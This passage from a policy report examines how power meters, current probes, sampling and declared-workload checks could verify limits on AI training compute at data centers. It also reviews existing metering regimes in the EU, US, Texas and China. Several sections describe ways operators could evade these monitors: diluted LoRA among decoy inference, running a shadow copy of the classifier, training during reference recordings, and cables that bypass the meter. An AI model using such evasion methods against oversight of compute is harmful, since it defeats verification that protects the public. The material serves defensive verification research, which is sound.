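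The exception was a diluted form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The update was spread among decoy inference and filled about 1% of each recording, too little to shift the averages that the classifier relies on. Adding a rule that looked for the dip itself brought detection back to at least 98%. LoRA works poorly for training a model from scratch, but it still matters here because the draft from Scher and colleagues also restricts refining existing models.

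Rahman and Tajdari played both sides over five rounds, inventing disguises and then refitting the classifier to detect them. In the last round, the evader could inspect the classifier's internals. One trick was to run a copy of the classifier alongside the training job and switch to other work whenever the copy began to flag the job. Detection rates for unfamiliar disguises fell to between 43% and 87% in that round, and diluted LoRA was again the hardest to detect. Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it caught every case of that kind. An operator who knows the classifier and has a disguise the verifier has never recorded therefore has a real advantage, at least for a while.

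Two of their results favor the verifier. First, disguised runs that used several chips together were at least 99.6% detectable, probably because traffic between chips leaves further traces. A large secret run needs many chips, though no test used more than eight. Second, on a desktop computer, some disguises made the main processor work so hard that power use outside the graphics chip rose to 180–230 watts, from about 70–80 watts in normal AI work. A smart plug recorded this increase, which did not appear in the graphics chip's own readings.

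They also argue that some trace of training must always remain, because training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as inference on it. That ratio holds for computation but is less certain for energy, because the A100 measurements described earlier showed that an operator can change how much energy each operation uses.

### Checking a chip against its declared work

Kimpson's method avoids the contest over disguises by describing only what is allowed. It works like this:

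1. Record each kind of declared work on the chip. In the experiment these were a language model writing answers, the same model reading prompts, and the chip sitting idle.
2. Cut the recordings into five-second windows and describe each window with 25 numbers, such as the share of its fluctuation at each range of frequencies. None of the numbers depends on the overall size of the current.
3. Fit a program called an isolation forest to the windows. It splits the collection at random, again and again, until each window stands alone. An unusual window takes only a few splits to separate, so it gets a high score.
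4. Set the alarm level with separate recordings of declared work, so that 5% of those windows score above it.
5. During monitoring, score a new window every second, and start an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows are above the level.

In the main test, Kimpson hid training episodes lasting five seconds to four minutes in workloads declared as inference. The monitor caught all 188 complete episodes. The median time from the first training step to detection was three seconds, excluding 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on.

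The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but this is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate because the chip was idle for all except about half an hour of that time. There were no alarms in that half hour, but it was so short that Kimpson calculates the true rate during inference could be as high as 6.3 an hour. Chips at a declared inference site are normally busy with customers' requests, so a longer test is most needed for the false-alarm rate during inference.

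With this method, an operator has to make training look like one specific declared job, which is harder than making it look unlike training. The experiment also showed that an ordinary classifier can fail badly on new recordings. Kimpson rebuilt the classifiers from Gargiulo and Kulp's published data and applied them to the new recordings. The version hardened against disguises labeled every window of genuine prompt reading as training. The original version made few such mistakes but completely missed one of three runs in which training shared the chip with inference. A verifier could not have known beforehand which of these failures would occur.

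The drawback is that an alarm shows only that a job is undeclared. Ordinary scientific computing kept the monitor in alarm almost constantly, and so did a training run that threw away all its updates. This is acceptable under an agreement that requires operators to declare every job, because an undeclared job already needs explaining, but without that requirement the alarms would be a nuisance.

### When the reference recording is wrong

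Everything depends on the recordings of declared work, which inspectors have to make on the operator's chips while the operator controls the software.

If inspectors forget to record one kind of declared work, that work will resemble nothing in the reference when the operator later runs it, so the alarm will go off and stay on. In one such test, the monitor was falsely in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle. A monitor in this state is useless, but the inspectors can tell and make the missing recording.

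If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspectors are recording, either training becomes part of what the program treats as normal, or it pushes the alarm level so high that later training scores below it. Neither hidden training nor declared work then raises an alarm, so from the outside the monitor looks just like one that works. Kimpson found that an honest mistake can have the same effect, if the recordings used to set the alarm level include work that is missing from those used to fit the program.

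A quiet monitor is therefore not evidence of compliance until someone has tested it. Inspectors can run some training themselves and check that the alarm goes off. Ordinary training isn't a hard enough test, because it looks so different from inference that a damaged monitor may flag it and still miss a disguised run. Inspectors would also need to confirm that no training took place during the original recording. Checking nuclear warheads against a reference warhead poses a similar difficulty, because someone first has to show that the reference is genuine.

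References also go out of date. A short reference recorded on a single day flagged 29% of the same inference on other days, so recordings should span several sessions. The experiment used one small model with 168 million weights. A commercial site may serve dozens of models and change them often, and each would need its own recordings. Nobody has measured how much work that would take or whether accuracy would drop.

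### Whose sensor is it?

Built-in readings are free and don't slow the chip down, but the operator's software collects them, so an operator could make up the numbers or replay readings from an inference job during a training run. Improving the classifier wouldn't prevent this. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if the chip reports readings along a path the operator can't tamper with, signs them with a key held in the hardware, and proves at startup that nobody has replaced the monitoring software.

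An outside probe belongs to the verifier, so the operator can change its readings only by tampering with it or changing what the chip does. But someone has to install the probe, protect it from tampering and probably keep staff at the site. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* assumes that agreements will rarely allow access this close to the chips, so it uses slower meters at the rack or building.

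The number of probes is another obstacle. The 500 MW campus in the earlier examples holds about 385,000 H100-equivalents, so if its chips were H100s, it would need 385,000 probes at one per chip. Newer chips do more work each, so there would be fewer to monitor. At the density of Meta's 150 MW site, which has 83,000 GB200s, a 500 MW campus would have about 277,000 chips. One probe per rack of 36 chips would reduce the number of probes to about 7,700, but nobody has tested whether one probe can monitor several chips at once. The probes might also be awkward to fit, because the H200 in both experiments is a plug-in card with its own power cables, whereas chips at the largest sites are mostly mounted on shared boards.

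If each of the 385,000 probes took ten million two-byte readings a second, together they would produce 7.7 terabytes of data a second. At 38,000 readings a second each, they would produce about 29 gigabytes a second, and small processors in the probes could reduce that to a few numbers per window. False alarms are harder to get rid of than excess data. One alarm per chip every 8.8 hours adds up to about 44,000 alarms an hour across the campus.

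### Sampling a fraction of the chips

A large training run uses many chips for a long time, so the verifier doesn't have to monitor all of them. If a fraction f of the chips is doing secret training, and the verifier puts n probes on chips chosen at random, the chance that every probe misses is

(1 − f)^n.

When the operator diverts a tenth of the campus, 29 probes are enough for a 95% chance that at least one is on a diverted chip. But a single alarm is weak evidence, because false alarms might be common. It would be better to wait until ten probes have been in alarm together for several minutes, which independent false alarms would almost never cause. The table gives the number of probes needed for a 95% chance that at least one is on a diverted chip, and for a 95% chance that at least ten are, for 90-day runs on the same campus.

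| Size of run (FLOP) | Chips in the run | Probes for at least one | Probes for at least ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | 3,600 | 19,000 |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 360 | 1,900 |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 35 | 190 |

Detecting even the smallest of these runs, at the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues, requires probes on only about 5% of the chips. The energy readings discussed earlier could not detect runs anywhere near that small. A few thousand well-placed probes could therefore detect more than a perfect meter on the building.

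But choosing chips at random works only if the operator can't tell which ones have probes. Probes are visible, so the operator could train on the other chips. If 5% of the chips have probes, that leaves 95% of the site for training. The verifier could put identical sealed boxes on every chip and secretly switch on a few, which would reduce data and false alarms but not installation work. It could also move a smaller set of probes around without warning. The monitor reacts within seconds, so short visits might be enough, provided the operator can't pause the run when inspectors arrive. Moving probes also requires a reference made on one chip to work on another of the same model, which Kimpson didn't test.

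Another possibility is to put a probe on one chip per server, since large jobs usually occupy whole servers. With eight chips to a server, that is about 48,000 probes. The operator could leave the monitored chip out of every job, but would lose an eighth of the capacity.

### Estimating the size of a run

None of these tests measures the size of a training run. Heim and colleagues treated that as a separate task, which they called compute accounting.

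A recent experiment on two linked V100s, an older Nvidia chip, tried to estimate a run's FLOP without looking at its code. The estimator had system-level access to the chips' power, memory activity and traffic with each other. In its simplest form it used power alone:

FLOP = (energy above idle − fixed overhead power × time) ÷ energy per operation

The experimenter set the constants using training runs of known size, then tested the formula on others. Across 88 kinds of run, the median error was 12.9%. Adding memory activity and traffic to the formula raised the error to 15.1%, while a small neural network that used all three signals reduced it to 10.4%.

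Deliberate attempts to fool the estimators raised the median error to around 25%, and the worst case understated the run by 41%. The neural network was the most accurate estimator when no one was trying to fool it, but also the easiest to fool. If 41% were the largest understatement an operator could achieve, a verifier could allow for it by investigating every run with an estimate above 59% of the limit. Six-second pauses also made the monitoring program count one run as four, which a verifier could correct by adding up all the work done on the same chips.

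These errors are far smaller than the range of hidden computation that Kimpson and colleagues found an energy meter can't rule out, because here the verifier knows more about the jobs. Every job was training, in 16-bit arithmetic, on chips that were busy at least 80% of the time. An operator who can choose another number format or mix in other work could hide much more computation. So this kind of estimate would be most useful after another test has identified a job as training. It would also need a different instrument from the probes above, which can't measure total energy because they record changes in current but not its steady level.

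### Reinforcement learning

None of the three chip-level studies reports a test on reinforcement learning, which developers used to build reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. In this method, the model writes many answers to a set of problems, a checker scores them, and a training step adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely before the model writes the next batch. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite earlier measurements in which writing took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time in each step. Their own figures were 49% and 58%, on work with shorter answers. Developers run the writing stage with the same software that serves customers.

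How hard this is to detect depends on how the work is divided among chips. Sharma and colleagues describe one arrangement where the same chips alternate between generating text and training. Kimpson's hidden training episodes alternated with inference on one chip in much the same way, so Kimpson's monitor would probably catch the training phases. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier might do worse, because most five-second recordings would contain no weight update.

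In the other arrangement, separate groups of chips write and train. A probe on a writing chip records only inference, so only probes on training chips can raise a useful alarm. In one of Sharma and colleagues' tests, 8 chips wrote and 24 trained, a split that would hardly affect a random sample. But if nine tenths of the chips were writing, a 320-chip job would have only 32 training chips, and the verifier would need about 34,000 probes, up from 3,600, for a 95% chance of covering at least one training chip.

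The writing stage does differ from ordinary service in some ways. Gholipour and colleagues point out that in the simplest setup, the whole batch waits for its longest answers while chips that finish early sit idle. That could create a slow rhythm in the power draw that customers' requests wouldn't produce, but this still has to be measured, and setups that overlap writing with training would blur it.

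*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* raises a worse case, in which a developer generates the answers on the 95% of its computing capacity that is under verification and trains covertly on the other 5%. On the 500 MW campus, 5% is about 19,000 chips. The other chips would be doing inference, as declared, so they would pass every test in this section. An agreement would have to specify whether that inference counts toward the size of the training run.

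This scheme has a weak point because the chips that generate the answers need the updated model. If the operator has declared a fixed set of weights, a verifier who reruns some of the declared inference with those weights should get different answers. The operator could update the model less often, which would hurt the training somewhat, or describe the changes as routine product updates.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that telling training from inference depends on their signatures staying distinct, and that the difference may fade as the two converge. A current probe also can't show where a model's text goes, which is one reason to monitor the network as well. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* makes network taps its default source of evidence.

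## What metering exists today, and what would a verifier need?

Every large data center on the grid has a meter, because the utility has to bill it. These meters commonly record how much energy the customer used in each 15-, 30- or 60-minute interval. The readings go to the utility and the customer, and neither normally publishes them.

A 15-minute meter takes 8,640 readings in 90 days, enough to show when a campus's load rose and whether its nightly minimum changed. Those readings could help a verifier notice a training run on otherwise idle chips. They can't show the power swings that repeat with each training iteration, about once a second, because detecting those takes at least two readings a second. Averaging over 15 minutes leaves at most 0.04% of such a swing, so the 13 MW swing estimated earlier for a diverted tenth of a 500 MW campus would shrink to less than 5 kW.

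A foreign verifier would need the host country's consent to see even these readings. Contracts between American utilities and data centers are also hard to get, because the utilities ask state regulators to keep them confidential, according to *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025), a Harvard study of how utilities shift data centers' costs to other customers.

### The European Union's reporting scheme

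The European Union requires operators to report on any data center with more than 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. EUDCA, the European data-center trade association, says they report to either a European database or a national platform. Figures for each calendar year are due by 15 May of the next year and cover energy use, computing equipment and data traffic, but don't separate training from inference.

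Many operators didn't comply at first. About 770 facilities, roughly 36% of those eligible, took part in the first round, according to IIR's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. Concerns about confidentiality then compromised the second round, and Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) describes continuing problems with data quality. The public sees mostly totals, on the European Commission's online dashboard. The Netherlands has published its data more openly than any other member state.

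Information on individual sites may later become public. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Commission proposed a rating scheme with a public label for each data center above 500 kilowatts. The European Parliament and the Council had two months to scrutinize it, and the Commission expects the first labels in 2027. The labels would use data that operators already report, so they would have the same gaps.

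Even complete annual reports would arrive late. A 90-day run that started on 1 January 2026 would finish around the end of March, but the report for that year would not be due until May 2027. In the earlier example, a run on idle chips raised the load of a 500 MW campus by almost 9% while it lasted, but it would raise the annual total by only about 2%.

### Surveys in the United States

The EIA, the US energy statistics agency, is only beginning to collect such data. In March 2026 it launched three pilot surveys, in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. It planned to ask each of the 196 companies it had identified there about at least one data center (EIA, 2026). In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the agency confirmed that answering was voluntary.

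On 27 November, the EIA proposed Form EIA-872, a national survey of every data center with at least 1 MW of computing capacity (Voltgrid News, *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey*, 2026). About 1,400 respondents would file once a year, starting in 2027 with data for 2026, and the agency would publish only aggregate figures. The public can comment until 26 January 2027, and the form still needs federal approval. The EIA estimates that reporting would cost $1,158,268 a year in total, or about $830 per response, and that each response would take nearly nine hours.

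The proposal leaves open whether companies would have to answer. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office argues that a 1974 law already lets the agency demand data from major energy users, but using that power may not be easy. Kearney reports that the agency's 2024 survey of cryptocurrency miners, which relied on emergency authority, stopped after two companies sued, calling it rushed and invasive.

Utilities may soon provide a second set of figures. They already report their electricity sales to the EIA every year, and a bill called BAAJA would make them report sales to data centers separately (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). As of 2 December, Congress had passed the bill and sent it to the president (Patel, 2026, *Congress Approves Bipartisan Energy Permitting Bill, Sends Measure to Trump*). A verifier could compare the utilities' figures with the operators' own reports,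 and a large mismatch would suggest that a site was missing from one of them. But both would record the electricity used by a diverted training run as ordinary data-center consumption.

商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), an article from Taiwan, reports that US federal regulators have approved a plan for utilities to list customers of 50 MW or more in a register. NERC has proposed reliability standards for computing loads of the same size on high-voltage connections. These measures are meant to keep the grid stable, but they could also give a verifier a list of large sites and perhaps better instruments near them.

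The think tank ARI's proposal comes closer to what a verifier would want. *Information is Power* (2026) calls for mandatory reports that separate computing from cooling and training from inference. Operators would still decide what counts as training, so someone would have to check that split.

### Texas and China

Texas regulates large loads more directly than most states. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, requires customers with new connections of 75 MW or more to disclose on-site backup generation and to have equipment that lets the grid operator cut their supply in an emergency. In September 2026, the grid operator was preparing to survey more than 400 data centers as part of an audit ordered by the governor (Weber 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*).

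Many data-center companies may not answer questions about their electricity use. When a Texas agency asked them about their water use, fewer than a third replied (Martinez, 2026, *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use*). They may take questions about electricity more seriously, since they depend on the grid operator for their connections.

China has more centralized monitoring. Under rules from 2018, an organization that uses energy equivalent to at least 10,000 tonnes of coal a year must file an annual report and connect to a government monitoring system. For a data center that runs only on electricity, the threshold is about 81 GWh a year, or a constant load of 9 MW. The readings go to government platforms and are not public. Chinese authorities can therefore watch large sites more closely than most governments can, but a foreign verifier would have to rely on data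 from the government it was checking. That data could be falsified, as the Fuzhou statistics were.

| Source of data | Sites covered | Interval | Who sees figures for one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing meters | Every site on the grid | Commonly 15 to 60 minutes | Utility and customer |
| EU reporting scheme | Above 500 kW of computing equipment | Yearly | Authorities; public labels planned for 2027 |
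| Form EIA-872 (proposed) | At least 1 MW of computing capacity | Yearly | EIA |
| Chinese monitoring system | Above roughly 9 MW | Online readings and a yearly report | Government |
| Meter for detecting training | Every declared site | At least twice a second | Verifier |

### A meter that both sides can trust

To get faster data, a verifier would need its own sensors on the supply cables, because the utility might belong to the state under inspection. The sensors would need an enclosure that shows if anyone has opened it. The device would timestamp each reading and sign it with a secret key, so that the verifier could detect any later change to the record. It would also have to report regularly, because otherwise an operator could unplug it for a weekend and blame a fault.

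A valid signature on a meter reading proves only that the reading came from that meter. An operator could leave the meter untouched and run a second cable around it. Inspectors would have to check the wiring against the building's plans and keep cameras on the places where someone could add a connection.

The host would want to know that a foreign device on its power supply contained no hidden transmitter and could not switch anything off. The verifier could bring several identical units, let the host choose some at random to take apart, and then install one of the others. Baker and colleagues call for both sides to vet monitoring devices extensively, but they list suitable sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures among the things that someone has to design or find.

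A slow meter helps with confidentiality. The cadence tracker uses only frequencies below 1.7 Hz, so the meter could filter out much higher frequencies and take four readings a second. At eight bytes each, that is less than 3 megabytes a day. The meter could store years of readings on site, run the tracker itself, and send the verifier only a score and any alarm. This would reveal much less about the host than a probe that takes millions of readings a second from a single chip.

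### Where the meters would go

On-site generators and batteries can hide activity from a meter on the grid connection, so a verifier would want meters on every grid connection and generator, and on the cables between the batteries and the chips. A campus with two grid connections, one generator plant and ten computing halls would need 13 meters. If the batteries were inside the racks, it would need thousands.

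Several meters also allow a check that doesn't depend on predicting anybody's workload. The electricity entering a campus has to equal what its equipment uses, after allowing for losses and for energy going into or out of batteries. Suppose the verifier measures 460 MW arriving from the grid and 500 MW going to the halls and cooling plant. The missing 40 MW must come from a generator that the operator didn't declare. If each total has a standard error of 0.5%, the combined error is

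√(2.3² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.4 MW,

and the smallest supply the verifier could reliably detect is about 14 MW. That is far better than the 100 MW limit that came from a 5% error in predicting the campus's load. But the check finds only hidden supplies and hidden connections. If the operator diverts chips and powers them from the declared connection, the totals will balance perfectly.

### Declared work and how to check it

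To interpret the readings, the verifier needs a declaration of each hall's number and type of chips, permitted use, and expected power range. The declaration should also list maintenance and load tests, which could otherwise look like violations. The operator would have to file it in advance, because a declaration made afterward could be written to fit any reading.

The verifier also has to confirm that the declared jobs were real, which it could do by rerunning a random sample and checking the results against the hashed records described earlier. If the jobs are of similar size, it would need as many reruns as it would need probes on random chips. That is 29 if a tenth of the jobs are false, and about 3,600 if the false jobs account for only 320 of the campus's chips.

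Rerunning jobs checks what the operator declared, but not whether it used spare chips for something else. The meters help detect such use, but the declared work leaves enough uncertainty in the energy reading (β) to hide a substantial run. An agreement could reduce this uncertainty by requiring operators to switch off chips they don't need. Operators would probably object, because they could no longer respond quickly to a peak in demand.

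### What happens after an alarm

The rules for investigating an alarm need to be in place before the first alarm occurs. A run on 10,000 H100-equivalents can pass 10^24 FLOP in one to three days, so inspectors who need two weeks to get visas may arrive after the run has ended and the chips have returned to serving customers. The operator should have to preserve its records as soon as an alarm goes off. Keeping inspectors on site may be worthwhile at the largest campuses.

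The number of investigations looks manageable if real data centers behave like the simulated ones. With daily restarts, the cadence test would produce about 180 false alarms a year across 500 sites. If each took two inspectors two days, that would be about 730 person-days of work, enough for three or four full-time employees. New chips, unusual customers or faulty meters could easily multiply the number of false alarms.

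An operator might also refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal as a violation of its procedures, and that other states could presume the refusing state has something to hide. Nuclear inspectors also face refusals, which can count against a state. Without such a rule, an operator could leave every alarm unresolved by claiming the explanation was a trade secret.

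### What it might cost

The EIA's estimate of $830 per response covers paperwork, so it doesn't show what an inspection system would cost. At the rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour used earlier, a campus with 385,000 H100-equivalents would bring in about $5 billion to $10 billion a year if customers rented all of them. If a verifier spent $10 million a year on meters and staff there, that would be about 0.1% to 0.2% of the campus's income.

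The $10 million is only an illustration, but it suggests that money would not be the main obstacle to installing a few dozen meters. Sensors on thousands of racks could cost much more. Baker and colleagues expect that sensor-based checks would also need separate trusted computing clusters to analyze the results. Any slowdown of the chips would also be expensive, since losing 1% of this campus's output would cost $50 million to $100 million a year.

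### Metering in three fuller designs

In Baker and colleagues' design, power measurement is part of one of six layers of verification:

1. Security features inside the chips log what they compute.
2. Network taps copy the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work.
3. Analog sensors, such as power meters, estimate total computation, while trusted computers rerun samples of the declared jobs.
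4. Whistleblower programs encourage staff to report violations.
5. Inspectors interview the people who run the data centers.
6. Intelligence agencies look for evidence on their own.

Each layer should eventually be enough to verify compliance by itself, so an operator would have to defeat all six. However, the group expects operators to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The personnel layers could start much sooner, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

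The six-layer monitoring design is meant for uses of AI that occupy thousands of chips for several months. The smallest run that fits is roughly 10^25 FLOP over 90 days, which needs about 3,200 H100-equivalents. A 90-day run at the 10^24 FLOP limit would need only about 320, so an agreement with that limit would need closer monitoring than the design is meant to provide.

Harack and colleagues put more weight on protecting secrets. They propose installing narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centers and building a separate data center that both sides have checked and trust. That center would run agreed tests on sensitive records and give the verifier the results without revealing the records. They assume that military and intelligence agencies will use AI and that an agreement may have to cover those uses, which rules out letting foreign inspectors read the logs. They judge that states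 could not verify rules on data-center computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

The draft agreement from Scher and colleagues is stricter. Inside monitored facilities, it allows a combination of inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, on-chip mechanisms, and reruns of declared jobs. If these methods can't show that chips are complying, the operator has to turn the chips off. Power metering is very useful in that case because it can confirm that the chips are off. But states would have to accept a large economic loss whenever the other methods couldn't show compliance.

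### What other methods can catch

The table compares several violations with the methods that might reveal them, assuming that the untested methods work as intended.

| What the operator does | Facility meters | Network taps | Rerunning declared jobs | Chip tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on idle chips | If the rise in load or the cadence is large enough | Yes | No | No |
| Trains in place of declared inference | Through the cadence | Yes | Yes | No |
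| Does the same with smoothing software | Probably not | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adds undeclared chips to the building | If the rise in load is large enough | Only on monitored cables | No | Yes |

Network taps are useful because they copy the data that chips send each other during training, which remains even when smoothing software hides the cadence from a power meter. Taps can also follow an updated model as it moves from one group of chips to another, which matters for reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues think engineers could fit some taps to existing chips, although the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip. Researchers still have to show that the copied data can prove that a cluster ran only its declared work.

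Inspectors can find physical changes that a meter might miss, such as a new cable between two halls or a generator behind a wall. They can also ask an engineer why a hall that supposedly serves customers needs so much fast networking. Chip tracking ensures that the declared inventory is complete. Without it, an operator could show inspectors one set of chips and train on another.

### Confidentiality and sovereignty

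Companies have reason to resist detailed reporting because a year of power readings could show a competitor how fast a service is growing, when it failed, and perhaps when a new model was in training. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), which represents technology companies, wants the EU scheme to balance transparency with business confidentiality. In *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label*, the law firm DLA Piper identifies confidentiality as the most notable difficulty with the existing reports.

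To protect commercially sensitive information in public statistics, ARI's *We can't manage what we can't measure* proposes that a third party anonymize the data before publication. A verifier can't use anonymous data, because it has to know which building to inspect. But it doesn't have to publish anything, and its device can keep the raw readings on site. Much of the commercial objection is to public disclosure, so a confidential arrangement could address it.

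Governments' objection is harder to answer, because a state may run military or intelligence work in the same data centers and may not want any of a rival's equipment on its power grid. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, since the openness needed to show compliance may also make a state less secure. They recommend keeping AI facilities away from sensitive sites where possible. That would help with new buildings, but not with a campus that already serves both civilian and military customers.

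Baker and colleagues warn that verification could also concentrate power, especially if the same system can shut down chips. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A power meter that can only measure poses less of this risk than a built-in off switch.

### Is partial metering worth having?

The usefulness of partial metering depends on which part is missing. If only some sites have meters, an operator who wants to cheat can use an unmetered one. The EU's first-round coverage of 36% may be good enough for estimating average efficiency, but it would be nearly useless for catching a violator who knew which sites were not covered. Koopmanschap and Barten's concern about small hidden sites also applies, because perfect metering of declared campuses could push violations elsewhere.

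Metering every declared site with imperfect instruments is a better compromise. Even a meter that can't rule out training may force an operator to slow a run, install smoothing equipment or give up paying work. Each of these burdens the operator or involves more people who could report the training. The readings would also help inspectors decide which campuses to visit first.

The strongest objection to metering is that governments might treat the absence of suspicious readings as proof of compliance and stop paying for inspections or network taps. A state that accepted a strict limit on that basis could fall behind a rival that was cheating. An agreement could reduce this risk by stating the smallest run its meters can detect and requiring other checks for smaller runs. Negotiators would then have to admit that verifying a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP would depend mostly on those other checks.
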